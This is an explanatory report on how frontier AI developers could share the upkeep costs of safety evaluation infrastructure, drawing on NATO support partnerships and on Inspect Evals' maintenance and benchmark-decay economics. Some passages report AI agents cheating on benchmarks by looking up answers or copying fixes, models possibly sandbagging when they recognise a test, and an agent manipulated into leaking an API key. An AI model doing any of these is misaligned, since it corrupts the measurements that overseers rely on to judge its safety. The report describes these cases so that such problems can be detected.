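# Cost Sharing for Safety Infrastructure among AI Developers

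## Buying safety tools and keeping them working

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for work on frontier AI safety, whose other members in 2025 were Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Safety infrastructure is the software, test material, computing set-ups and channels that developers use repeatedly to test and report on their models, try to block dangerous uses of them, and pass on warnings about threats. Cost sharing means that several developers split the continuing expense of this infrastructure, while each keeps its own purchases, models and products.

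### The tools

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation framework is software that runs evaluations on many models in a standard way. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released one such framework, Inspect, as open-source software in May 2024. Researchers can use Inspect to set up a multi-step test, run it on different models, score the answers and log what each model did. Developers also need questions and tasks to run on a framework, and some of these come from shared collections such as Inspect Evals, a companion library of more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

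Many tests now require a model to take actions, such as writing and running code, as well as answer questions. Running untrusted code on an office network is risky, so testers use sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer systems where a model can act without reaching anything important. AISI has a sandboxing toolkit that other government institutions have adopted for their own evaluations.

A safeguard classifier is a program, usually a smaller AI model, that monitors a model in use by reading users' requests or the model's replies and flagging the dangerous ones. One example is Llama Guard, which Meta has released for others to download. Channels for reporting threats are agreed ways for one company to warn others. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025, though Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate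 AI Safety Risks*, notes that few details of how it works are public.

These tools need a good deal of less visible supporting infrastructure. AISI's Engineering Playbook, a guide to its own set-up, divides the whole system into five layers: the framework, the sandboxes, a gateway that records and limits calls to model providers, the platform on which researchers work, and the large computers that host the biggest downloadable models. AISI says that every team attempting serious evaluation builds much of this from scratch. If that is right, several organisations are paying for the same work at the same time, which is the basic argument for sharing costs.

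### Acquisition, upkeep and lifecycle cost

The acquisition cost of a tool is the one-time cost of buying or building it. Its upkeep cost is the recurring cost of keeping it usable, which includes repairs, updates, computing, staff and security. Its lifecycle cost is everything the owner spends on it from purchase to retirement. For a tool that stays in service for T years,

L = A + U₁ + U₂ + … + U_T

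where L is the lifecycle cost, A the acquisition cost and U the upkeep cost of each year, with any expense of shutting the tool down counted in the last year.

The developer's yearly upkeep has two parts. P is the cost of work that concerns only this developer, such as connecting the tool to its own unreleased models. K is what it spends on components that other developers also have. If the developers do the common work once for everybody, at a total cost of C, and this developer pays a fraction s of that, its upkeep changes from P + K to P + sC. It saves money in any year when sC is less than K. A and P do not change.

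Suppose three developers each spend $2 million a year maintaining a test system, and $1.2 million of that goes to the same chores, such as patching the sandbox and rewriting connections whenever a model provider changes its interface. A single team could do these chores for all three for $1.8 million a year, which is more than any one developer spends on them now because the team has to satisfy three sets of users. If the developers split that evenly, each pays $0.6 million, and its total yearly upkeep drops from $2 million to $1.4 million. Sharing upkeep doesn't recover the money each developer already spent building its system.

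That last point is a reason to treat upkeep separately. A developer that already has its tools can't save any more on acquiring them, but it pays for upkeep as long as it uses them. Companies that never planned anything together can therefore start sharing upkeep later, if their tools turn out to have enough in common.

### What counts as shared upkeep

Four conditions define the arrangement. First, each party buys or builds its own tools and owns them alone, so it can use, alter or scrap them without asking the others. Second, the parties' tools have some component in common. Third, the parties agree to pay together for the recurring work on that component. Fourth, they have a rule for dividing the bill. A party that leaves keeps its tools but no longer receives the jointly funded work.

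The parties may still need to own a few things jointly, such as the servers on which a shared maintenance team checks its repairs. The arrangement still meets the definition, because those servers are used to maintain the tools, and the tools themselves remain separately owned.

Joint purchasing is the arrangement most similar to cost sharing and the easiest to confuse with it. Buyers pool their orders to get a lower price, and afterwards each may maintain its goods alone. In a joint laboratory, the members own the tools in common, and a member that leaves does not take them with it. Charitable grants involve neither shared tools nor a service in return. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund supports independent research, and its donors need not share any software.

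Developers can share information and set standards without sharing costs. One company can tell a rival about a dangerous flaw, and each can then pay for its own repair. A standard specifies how tools should work and may make them similar enough for shared upkeep to become practical, but each company still pays to meet it. Two developers with separate contracts may also each pay the same supplier to fix the same fault. The supplier may do the work once and charge for it twice, keeping the saving unless the customers bargain together.

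Shared maintenance of safety tools is not a separate category in the existing discussion of cooperation between developers. Felstead lists six forms of cooperation: joint safety testing, incident sharing, information sharing, pooling of computing and other resources, agreed pauses in development, and standard-setting. Resource pooling comes closest because it gives several companies access to the same infrastructure, but the description does not specify who owns the tools or pays to maintain them. The joint evaluation exercise that OpenAI and Anthropic conducted in 2025 is a form of safety testing, and two companies can complete such an exercise without taking on ongoing shared costs.

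### Four hard cases

Inspect is an open-source framework with no purchase price, but adopting it takes time and work, so there is still an acquisition to keep separate from maintenance. AISI reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three months trying Inspect out before it dropped the software it had written itself. Inspect's secure sandboxes were among the features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR, another evaluator, built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect. Each organisation controls its own copy and whatever it has added, which counts as ownership here because the definition does not require exclusive rights in the underlying design.

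AISI develops Inspect at public expense and counts more than 240 contributors to the code. Some users therefore contribute labour while others contribute nothing, and no rule divides the cost of maintaining it. Inspect is currently a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude people who don't pay. It would become a case of shared upkeep if a group of users agreed to fund its maintenance in set proportions.

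If one developer owns a secret collection of test items and lets two competitors use it for a fee, the competitors are renting. The fee may well pay for new items, but the competitors own none of them and lose access when the loan ends. The three developers would share upkeep if each held its own copy, or its own collection in the same format, and they jointly paid someone to check items for errors and replace those that had leaked. They would then have to trust one another, or a third party, with the questions.

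Reserved computing capacity is a recurring expense, but it counts as upkeep only to the extent that it keeps a tool usable. A developer that runs a test on its own new model is using the tool, so that computing isn't upkeep. If companies reserve machines together and take turns running their own tests, they are jointly buying computing. If they reserve the machines to check that all the old tests still run correctly after every change to a common framework, the expense is upkeep. One reservation could easily serve both purposes, and the companies would then have to measure how much computing went to each.

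Developers can jointly retain outside testers, paying a regular fee to keep a team available to attack each company's models in turn. The fee recurs like upkeep, but it buys a service rather than maintaining a tool the developers own. Only the hours the team spends maintaining the developers' own tools, such as repairing a faulty scoring program they all use, count as shared upkeep. A real agreement might well put both kinds of work in one contract, but the distinction matters because a tester's report on one company's model mainly benefits that company, while the repaired program benefits all of them.

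### Defence support partnerships

The closest precedent is in military logistics. States that own the same weapon have long shared the cost of maintaining it, and NATO members do so through the NATO Support and Procurement Agency (NSPA). NSPA (2022) describes a support partnership as a legal framework in which two or more nations "organise common logistics support for a given weapon system". Many of the partnerships in the agency's March 2024 list of users are named after equipment, including Patriot air-defence missiles, Leopard tanks and particular models of radar. The agency's general manager told Michell, in *A Decade of Support*, that the partnership framework dates from the early 1960s. The agency's forerunner, which NATO set up in 1958, had 25 staff and looked after three main weapon systems.

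When two or more member states want a support partnership, the supervisory board of NSPA's parent organisation establishes it and creates a committee to govern it. Every NATO state has a seat on the board. The committee has authority over the partnership's work, and NSPA carries it out. By the end of 2025, NSPA was managing 44 support partnerships.

According to NATO (2022), the agency's customers fund it on a "no profit - no loss" basis. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* allows the Secretary of Defense to join such partnerships and to contribute to setting up shared facilities and to a revolving fund for stocks of supplies. It requires every agreement to provide for joint management and for "equitable sharing" of administrative costs and the costs of legal claims, but it contains no formula for what is equitable.

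### Rocket launchers, step by step

The partnership for artillery rockets and missiles shows how this works. Among other things, it supports the Multiple Launch Rocket System, an armoured tracked vehicle that fires rockets from two pods of six.

1. *The states acquire launchers.* France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom each have their own fleets, but their purchases were not wholly independent. Shephard Media reports that a European consortium built the launcher under licence for all four. This weakens the launchers as an example of separate acquisition, and it also helps to explain why the fleets are alike enough to maintain together.

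2. *The states bring common needs to the agency.* When the launchers' fire-control system, the equipment that aims and fires the rockets, needed an upgrade, NSPA managed the contract on behalf of France and Germany. The other two states that had bought from the consortium did not take part in that contract, so members evidently need not join in every job.

3. *The agency organises the work and the proof that it succeeded.* NSPA worked with industry and the two states through a series of tests that ended in acceptance firings, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NSPA completes European Multiple Launch Rocket System firing test campaign*. One set of trials served both armies.

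4. *Spare parts circulate.* When NSPA had a number of old launchers dismantled, the project recovered about 94% of their weight for reuse or recycling. Some parts went to the German fleet and others to the British one, and further assemblies went to NSPA's own workshop as stock for future repairs, Defence Industry Europe reports.

5. *The cycle starts again.* NSPA plans to contract for the next generation of the fire-control software, which it presents as necessary to the launchers' long-term viability.

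For some equipment, the agency also offers direct exchange, in which a customer hands in a broken part and receives a working one from stock. According to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2023 Financial Statements* (2024), the agency then repairs the broken part for the next customer, unless it is beyond repair or the repair would cost more than 65% of the price of a new one.

One user can buy on behalf of the others, so a separate agency is not essential. The Bundeswehr's *KoopLog LEOBEN Frontend* describes how countries that use the Leopard tank can send orders for spare parts to the German armed forces. The German purchasing office combines these with its own orders where possible, gets a better price for the larger quantity and checks the quality of the parts that arrive. Among commercial rivals, this arrangement would let one company see what its competitors need and when.

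### From spare parts to whole weapons

Support partnerships have expanded beyond upkeep into buying equipment. Before 2015, American sales to them were generally limited to spare and repair parts, according to DSCA's *Multinational Foreign Military Sales (FMS)* (2020), a policy memo from the Pentagon agency that oversees arms sales. NSPA then widened its charter to include buying major equipment. Congress also broadened the American law on these partnerships. In 2013 it replaced "a specific weapon system" with the looser "activities" in its description of what a partnership supports, in 2018 it added procurement partnerships, and in 2022 it added acquisition to the provision's title. The ammunition partnership, which has 26 member states, now exists largely for procurement.

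For this reason, the agency's overall figures are a poor measure of spending on shared upkeep. NSPA reports that the 44 partnerships and two larger multinational programmes accounted for 87% of its turnover of about €10 billion in 2025, but that sum includes purchases of new missiles and aircraft as well as repairs.

In one of the two larger programmes, twelve nations jointly own and operate three C-17 transport aircraft. When the Netherlands wanted to buy more flight hours permanently, the programme's governing bodies set up a working group to consider how to provide them. A state with its own aircraft would have flown them more without consulting others. Frontier developers race to release new models, so they would presumably want the same freedom with their test systems.

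### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Unlike NATO's members, who are allies, frontier developers compete with one another and must consider competition law before they agree on anything. They also have no legal framework like NATO's, under which a new partnership shares in NATO's legal personality from the day the board establishes it.

States that share spare parts save mostly through bulk prices and by holding one reserve instead of several, because a part that goes into a German launcher is no longer available for a British one. But once one programmer has repaired a piece of software, every user can copy the repair at almost no cost. Sharing could therefore save AI developers proportionally more than it saves armies, though it also gives each developer a stronger reason to wait for someone else to make the repair.

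Military equipment lasts for decades. The recovered launcher parts are to sustain the German fleet until at least 2035. NATO's AWACS radar aircraft are older still. The U.S. Code dates the agreement behind them to December 1978, and in 2025 NSPA was taking parts from retired engines to keep them flying. When a partnership will run that long, states have time to negotiate it slowly. An AI test may stop being informative long before its owners agree on who pays for it. This suggests attaching any partnership to longer-lived tools, such as frameworks and sandboxes, and treating test items as supplies that need constant replacement. Even military stock can lose value unnoticed. NATO's auditors found that NSPA held €430 million of inventory at its main site at the end of 2023 and had not, in recent years, reviewed whether those items had lost value.

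The most serious difference is that members of a support partnership start with identical equipment. A part from one launcher fits another, so the members know from the outset what they have in common. AI developers' tools do similar jobs but aren't interchangeable. The developers' habit of building from scratch makes sharing attractive, but it also leaves them less to share. Inspect is a partial exception. METR and Apollo Research both build on it, so a fault in Inspect affects both, but METR designed its own cloud platform on top. Frontier developers that adopted a common framework would probably also have real costs to share for the framework and its sandboxes, but much less to split in the layers that connect to each company's own models.

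## What it costs to keep evaluations working

How much developers could save by sharing upkeep depends on what the work involves and how much of it they have in common. Inspect Evals, the library of ready-made tests for the Inspect framework, is a useful case because its maintainers have published an account of their work and a funding request with a budget.

### Who runs Inspect Evals

AISI develops Inspect itself, but it created Inspect Evals with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Before then, organisations tended to write their own versions of the same benchmarks. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, JJ Allaire blamed this for duplicated work and a lack of peer review. Early benchmarks in Inspect Evals included SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in published software, and Cybench, which tests hacking skill.

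The library's first examples appeared in May 2024, and it officially launched in November. AISI hired Arcadia Impact to manage it from January 2025, and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, supported volunteer coordination. By November 2026 the maintainer was Generality Labs, a London non-profit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks.

Arcadia Impact lists AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND among the library's users. Some build new tests on top of the library's, and others run its tests to check that their equipment is set up correctly for a new model before serious testing begins. No frontier developer is on the list, though Allaire says frontier labs have contributed code to the Inspect framework itself. Inspect may therefore be a better candidate for sharing among developers than the library.

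### Why tests break

Evaluations rely on software packages that other people write and update. Some evaluations stopped working entirely when software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, moved to version 4.0.0. Arcadia Impact also describes a failure in which a changed package makes a test behave differently and nobody notices. This is probably worse, because the test still produces a score.

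Two releases of the library give an idea of how constant this work is. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), released on 25 September, needed Inspect 0.3.261 or later and did not support Python 3.14, a recent version of the language. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released two months later, needed Inspect 0.3.285 or later and could run all but one of its evaluations on Python 3.14. Someone has to make and test such changes even when the benchmarks stay the same.

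Evaluations also need repair when models' interfaces change. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They had to keep repairing the scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. Several scaffolds broke when OpenAI removed one option from its interface for two models. A widely used connector at first lacked support for GPT-5's reasoning. Some providers replaced the model behind an existing address without notice, so a tester could repeat a test and unknowingly measure a different model.

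Other faults are in the test items. When Kapoor and colleagues went through their run logs, they found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the problems. One benchmark told agents not to guess, which led some models to withhold answers they had found. In another, which simulates airline customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). One scaffold for the airline benchmark also leaked data. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they had to discard the results.

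This kind of repair benefits everyone who uses the test equally and requires no access to a developer's unreleased model. Writing new items to replace those that have become too easy for models is a separate expense.

### Reviewing contributed tests

Volunteers wrote many of the library's tests, which saved programming time but created a good deal of reviewing. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe what they learned from eight months of maintaining more than 70 evaluations. They organised volunteers into five-week cohorts, in which one project manager oversaw between five and ten engineers. Each contribution went through several stages:

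1. The engineer wrote a plan setting out the test's scope, its scoring and how to verify it. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before any programming started.
2. The engineer translated the published benchmark into Inspect's format, and a partner tried the result on part of the data.
3. Automatic checks confirmed that the basic functions worked. A person also read the logs to make sure that a strong model or a human could complete the tasks, since a broken tool can make a capable model look weak.
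4. The team ran frontier models on a sample of the test and compared the scores with the published ones. A difference of more than 5% called for an investigation.

Investigations were fairly common because benchmark authors often leave out settings such as the exact version of the model they tested. The team also had to repeat its manual tests whenever the code changed, so reviewing is a recurring cost, even for a test that has already passed.

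Computing costs limited how thorough the fourth stage could be. Contributors ran the entire test where they could, but often used a random sample that cost no more than $100 or covered 10–20% of the items. At $100 each, checking 70 evaluations against a single model would cost $7,000. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that small samples add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

A model may also answer the same question differently each time, so the team needed to know how often to repeat it. In the method that Abbas and colleagues describe, the tester takes 100 random questions and puts each to the model ten times. The tester then looks for a number of repeats, K, such that

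E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

Repeating each question makes its average score more reliable, because the random variation between answers is divided by the number of repeats. The benefit shrinks once that variation is small compared with the variation between different questions' average scores. Suppose the variation between repeated answers to one question averages 0.10, and the variation between questions is 0.12. With one attempt per question, random variation is nearly as large as the real differences between questions. Five attempts reduce it to 0.02 at five times the cost, and further repeats add little.

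### Three months' budget

In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 in donations on Manifund, a charitable funding site. It had asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of 3 full-time staff, but expected £53,000 for September to November, enough for 1.2. Its previous capacity had been 1.5. The donations would bring the budget to £90,000 and cover staff costs for the equivalent of about three people. Donors gave the full amount, although one donor, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that a large funder should be providing hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

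At that rate, the team would spend £360,000 a year. The library then held just over 90 evaluations, so each would cost about £4,000 a year. This is a rough average, since the budget also covered improvements, fundraising and new tests, and an agentic test with its own sandbox surely needs more work than a list of multiple-choice questions.

Almost all of this money was for people's time. The maintainers had promised to respond to bug reports and new code within three days, and they calculated that keeping this promise more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of programming. Without the donations, they expected to have fewer than 45.

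In September 2025, six people at AISI and two at CAISI gave the maintainers detailed feedback. Among their complaints was that users had to check implementations they did not trust. So an underfunded shared library doesn't necessarily save its users money. If each organisation repeats the checks privately, they all still pay for the work, but nobody adds up the total.

### Why the library stopped accepting code

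Inspect Evals grew to more than 120 evaluations, comprising over 200 tasks, in a single software package. Its *About the Register* explains why the maintainers considered this unsustainable.

One difficulty was that a test gives reproducible results only if the software it depends on stays the same, but the tests in a package have to work with one another's software. If one test requires version 3 of a component and another requires version 4, a user cannot simply install both. The maintainers could put each test in its own isolated environment, but this would make the library harder to use and develop.

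The other difficulty was quality control. Users wanted reliable tests, and the maintainers knew no easy way to promise that without fully reviewing every submission. But full reviews put contributors off and took more work than the team could keep up as the number of submissions grew.

On 8 May 2026 the library stopped accepting code for new evaluations and became a register. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. Each repository must use Inspect, mark its tests in the standard way, list the software it needs and fix the exact versions of any outside material. Users install each registered test separately, so that updating one can't break another.

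This makes authors responsible for most of the upkeep of new tests. If a package changes or a user finds a wrong answer in the scoring, the author has to fix the test. The central team still maintains the directory, its documentation and some quality checks, most of which inform users without blocking a submission. It also maintains the older evaluations, although by September 2026 it accepted code for them only from contributors it had approved in advance. Everyone else could report a problem and send logs demonstrating it.

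The change did remove the need to make registered tests compatible with one another. Authors also know their own tests better than a central team can. But many of them are researchers who publish a benchmark and then start on something else. In its 2025 request, Arcadia Impact had warned that authors have too little incentive to do time-consuming quality checks, and that without the library people would have to run unmaintained research code. Under the register, people could again have to run unmaintained code for tests whose authors lose interest.

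Helm, a tool for installing programs on groups of servers, made the same choice when it moved from one large collection of packages to a directory of separately maintained ones. As a compromise, a group of developers could pay a team to maintain only the tests that several of them use and leave the rest to their authors.

### The price of each run

Published figures on evaluation costs mostly cover running tests rather than maintaining them. Running tests is, however, often the largest part of what a developer spends on evaluation.

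Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) later put the total at about $46,000 for 242 runs, each taking an agent through a whole benchmark. Testing one agent on all the benchmarks Ndzomga selected cost a median of roughly $800. The most expensive run cost $2,829 and used GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and reasoning.

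Published evaluation costs can be inaccurate because they don't always account correctly for the discount that providers give on text a model has recently processed. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one run as $41.76, though the published figure was $489.29.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared three frontier models and found that, by June 2026, one pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, depending on the model. A version of the benchmark that includes images cost up to $2,270. Teams often run a benchmark dozens of times while they adjust an agent, and they pay for each run.

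The cost of testing has risen sharply for the newest models. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on a collection of benchmarks, paid $109 to test OpenAI's GPT-4o and $81 to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In June 2026, a full run cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, The Decoder reported. Part of the increase comes from harder tests, because the collection of benchmarks had changed in between. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the next version, Fable 5.1, cost 20% more per task.

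Meanwhile, Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the price of any fixed level of ability has dropped about thirteenfold a year since 2023. The two trends are compatible because new models do more work on harder tasks, often at a higher price. A university that tests last year's level of ability benefits much more from falling prices than a frontier developer, which has to test its newest model.

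Running costs also differ widely between models released at about the same time. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an average of $0.04 per task for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and $3.25 for Fable 5. If developers pooled their running costs and split them evenly, the makers of cheap models would subsidise the makers of expensive ones.

Reliable results cost even more because they require repeated runs. Hugging Face calculates that doing every run in Kapoor and colleagues' study eight times would have raised the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

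### Paying for graders

Computers can grade many tests automatically, but some answers need judgement. PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 20 research papers, using 8,316 grading criteria. Hugging Face estimates that running one agent through it costs about $8,000 in model fees. Grading with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, adds $1,320. Grading with the larger o1 would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, which is about twice the cost of running the agent.

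These fees are for AI graders, and Hugging Face's figures don't include pay for human graders. Experts are also needed to establish what counts as a good result. RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, compares models against 71 attempts by human experts. Every later user of a test can reuse such a baseline and any written grading criteria, but someone still has to grade what each new model produces.

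### Ways to run less

Ndzomga found that testers could rank agents in nearly the right order using only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable, especially for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. A ranking may be enough for a customer choosing between agents, but this shortcut is less useful for safety decisions because a developer needs the score to know whether its model has crossed a danger threshold.

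Shi and colleagues instead stopped runs early. They trained a small program on the logs of other agents to predict whether a task would succeed, and ended the run once the prediction was confident enough. Across three benchmarks this cut between 13% and 26% of the steps, and the predictions were right 89–97% of the time. Developers that shared old logs could train such predictors together and each save on later runs. However, the method predicts only success or failure, and a tester looking for dangerous behaviour would presumably want to see how the run ended.

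The simplest saving is to avoid running the same test twice. Hugging Face describes a frontier lab, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to test overlapping models on overlapping benchmarks. It supports a common format for publishing detailed results, and Abbas and colleagues propose a shared database of trusted logs. Shared results could help developers that compare their products with rivals' released models, but they can't replace the tests a developer runs on a model nobody else has.

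### Storage and security

Storage for this library costs very little. AISI recommends 100 GB of free disk space, which an ordinary laptop can provide. Most of the tests need only 0.5 GB of memory, though a few need 32 GB.

Security is more expensive and harder to predict. In March 2026 an attacker found a web application that a METR researcher had built with an AI coding tool and left open to the internet. A fault in the application had silently disabled its login check. According to METR (2026), the attacker got an AI agent in the system to reveal the key METR used to pay for public models, and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not lose that money.

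ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that METR was used to heavy consumption and did not notice the extra usage, and that it had no way at the time to set a spending limit on its keys. After this attack and another attempt in May, METR hired a security lead, began expanding its security staff and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

One bad incident involved credits worth $600,000, more than Inspect Evals would have spent on maintenance in a year at its 2025 rate. This suggests that a budget covering only programmers would be too small, though one incident is not enough to estimate yearly security costs. A team with access to several developers' systems would also be a more attractive target than any one evaluator.

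### What several developers could pay for once

The itemised bill divides roughly as follows.

| Part of the bill | Work that one team could do for everyone | Work that each developer must pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Software dependencies | Updating common frameworks and tests | Updating its own additions |
| Model interfaces | Repairing connections to public models | Connecting its unreleased models |
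| Faulty items | Finding and correcting errors | Correcting its private tests |
| Code review | Checking contributions to common tests | Checking its own code |
| Computing | Checking that common tests still work after a change | Running tests on its own models |
| Graders | Writing criteria and collecting human comparisons | Grading its models' answers |
| Storage | Keeping common test files and public results | Keeping its own copies and private logs |
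| Security | Looking for flaws in common code | Protecting its keys, models and internal systems |

AISI's Engineering Playbook can help with the last column, but it shares knowledge more than maintenance work. Its containment section, for example, explains how to match a sandbox's strength to the danger of the work. Its gateway for calls to model providers is the kind of protection METR lacked. AISI lets researchers adopt single components and plans to keep updating the guide. An organisation that follows it avoids some design work, but still has to run its own gateway and platform.

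The maintenance that developers could pay for jointly is probably not very expensive by their standards. If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum had evenly split a £360,000 yearly bill for Inspect Evals, each would have paid £60,000. At the exchange rate implied by Arcadia Impact's request, £360,000 would buy about 50 runs of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks on Fable 5. A developer testing its own model doesn't pay the public price for computing, but it may well run far more tests than that, so sharing maintenance would leave much of its evaluation spending unchanged. The developer may benefit more from having fewer undetected faults than from the savings, since a broken test can waste an expensive run or make a dangerous model look safe.

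## How quickly tests go out of date

A test can stop being informative as models improve, even if it is kept in good repair. Its owner then has to pay for new questions or tasks. How often this happens affects the size of a shared bill and what kind of cost-sharing agreement would be suitable.

### How tests lose their value

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer be used to tell them apart. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that models took only eighteen months to outperform people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks. Saturation is a particular problem for safety tests. While a model fails a dangerous task, its developer has some evidence that it lacks the ability. Once the model passes every task, the developer knows only that its ability is at least as great as the hardest task required.

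In 2026, METR's test tasks became too easy to measure some models reliably. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and times skilled people on most of them. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer and finds where the curve crosses 50%. This only works if the model fails some of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so its time horizon could only be estimated as between 5 and 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). On 8 May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

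Contamination occurs when test items leak into training data, which inflates scores. It can happen by accident, since developers gather training text from the web, where benchmark authors often publish their questions. Esposito and Zhang argue that easy items are more likely to leak because specialists tend to write the hard ones in controlled settings and circulate them less widely.

A developer can also optimise a model for a test's format or scoring rule, which raises the model's score more than its ability. Models find shortcuts themselves, too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the coding test SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' version history. METR searches its runs for this kind of cheating by hand, with keywords and with AI models, and several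 people then check the suspicious runs.

The last way a test can go out of date is for a model to recognise it. The model might then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or fail on purpose to hide an ability. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review also caught many cases of cheating. New questions in the same style may not help, because the model could recognise them just as easily. Testers have to repeat a check like METR's for each new model, and METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions, so developers can't easily pay for such a check once for everybody.

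### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which many developers reported scores when they released a model, shows several of these problems together. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers independently checking each one. OpenAI removed the faulty problems and published the test in August 2024. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended that other developers stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision.

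The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. It chose 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. One, for example, required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole test. A model without prior knowledge of the problems would therefore have struggled to score much above 84%, so the test was close to saturation at 81%.

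OpenAI also checked whether models had seen the test problems in training. It had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Each reproduced the original human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on the release notes of the software it was repairing.

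Only the contamination developed over time. The faulty problems were in the test from the start, but they mattered less when models also failed many of the sound ones. A more thorough review in 2024 might have kept the test useful for longer.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after four and a half months, on 8 July 2026, the date given in Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, the best model must have passed some broken tasks, since only about 70% are sound.

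These audits took a lot of work. For SWE-Bench Pro, software flagged 286 suspect tasks and five engineers reviewed each one, for a total of at least 1,430 reviews. OpenAI paid for this work, although every company that used the test had the same interest in the result.

### A model of how tests decay

Esposito and Zhang set out an economic model of this process. They start with a single test item, which is most useful when some leading AI models pass it and others fail. An item that every model passes reveals nothing about which is better, and neither does one that every model fails. They write the item's discriminating power, meaning how well it separates the leading models, as

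dⱼ = φ(θⱼ − cₜ)(1 − zⱼ)

Here dⱼ is the discriminating power of item j, θⱼ is its difficulty, and cₜ is the capability of the leading models at time t, on the same scale as difficulty. The function φ is never negative and has a single peak where θⱼ equals cₜ, so it shrinks as the item becomes too easy or too hard. The item's exposure, zⱼ, runs from 0, when the item is entirely new to developers and models, to 1, when leaks or optimisation against the test have made it entirely predictable.

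Suppose φ is 1 when difficulty and capability match and 0.5 when they are one unit apart. When capability is 5, a new, secret item with a difficulty of 5 has a discriminating power of 1. A year later the item's wording is the same, but capability has risen to 6 and the item's exposure is 0.4, so its discriminating power is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3.

The next step is to add up the items, giving more weight to the important ones. The total, B, is the validity of the whole benchmark. Random error in a model's score is proportional to 1/B, so when validity halves, the error doubles. Validity then changes over time according to

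Bₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Bₜ + A

where δ is the share of validity that the benchmark loses in each period and A is the validity that its owners add by writing new items. The loss is faster when AI models are more capable or know more about the items. If the owners do nothing, A is zero and the benchmark decays. To keep it where it is, they have to add δB in every period.

A useful replacement has to be about as hard as the leading models can manage, so its difficulty must rise with cₜ. Esposito and Zhang assume that harder items cost more to write, and that each further step in difficulty adds more to the cost than the one before, because fewer people can write them. A benchmark's owners therefore pay more and more for the same amount of information.

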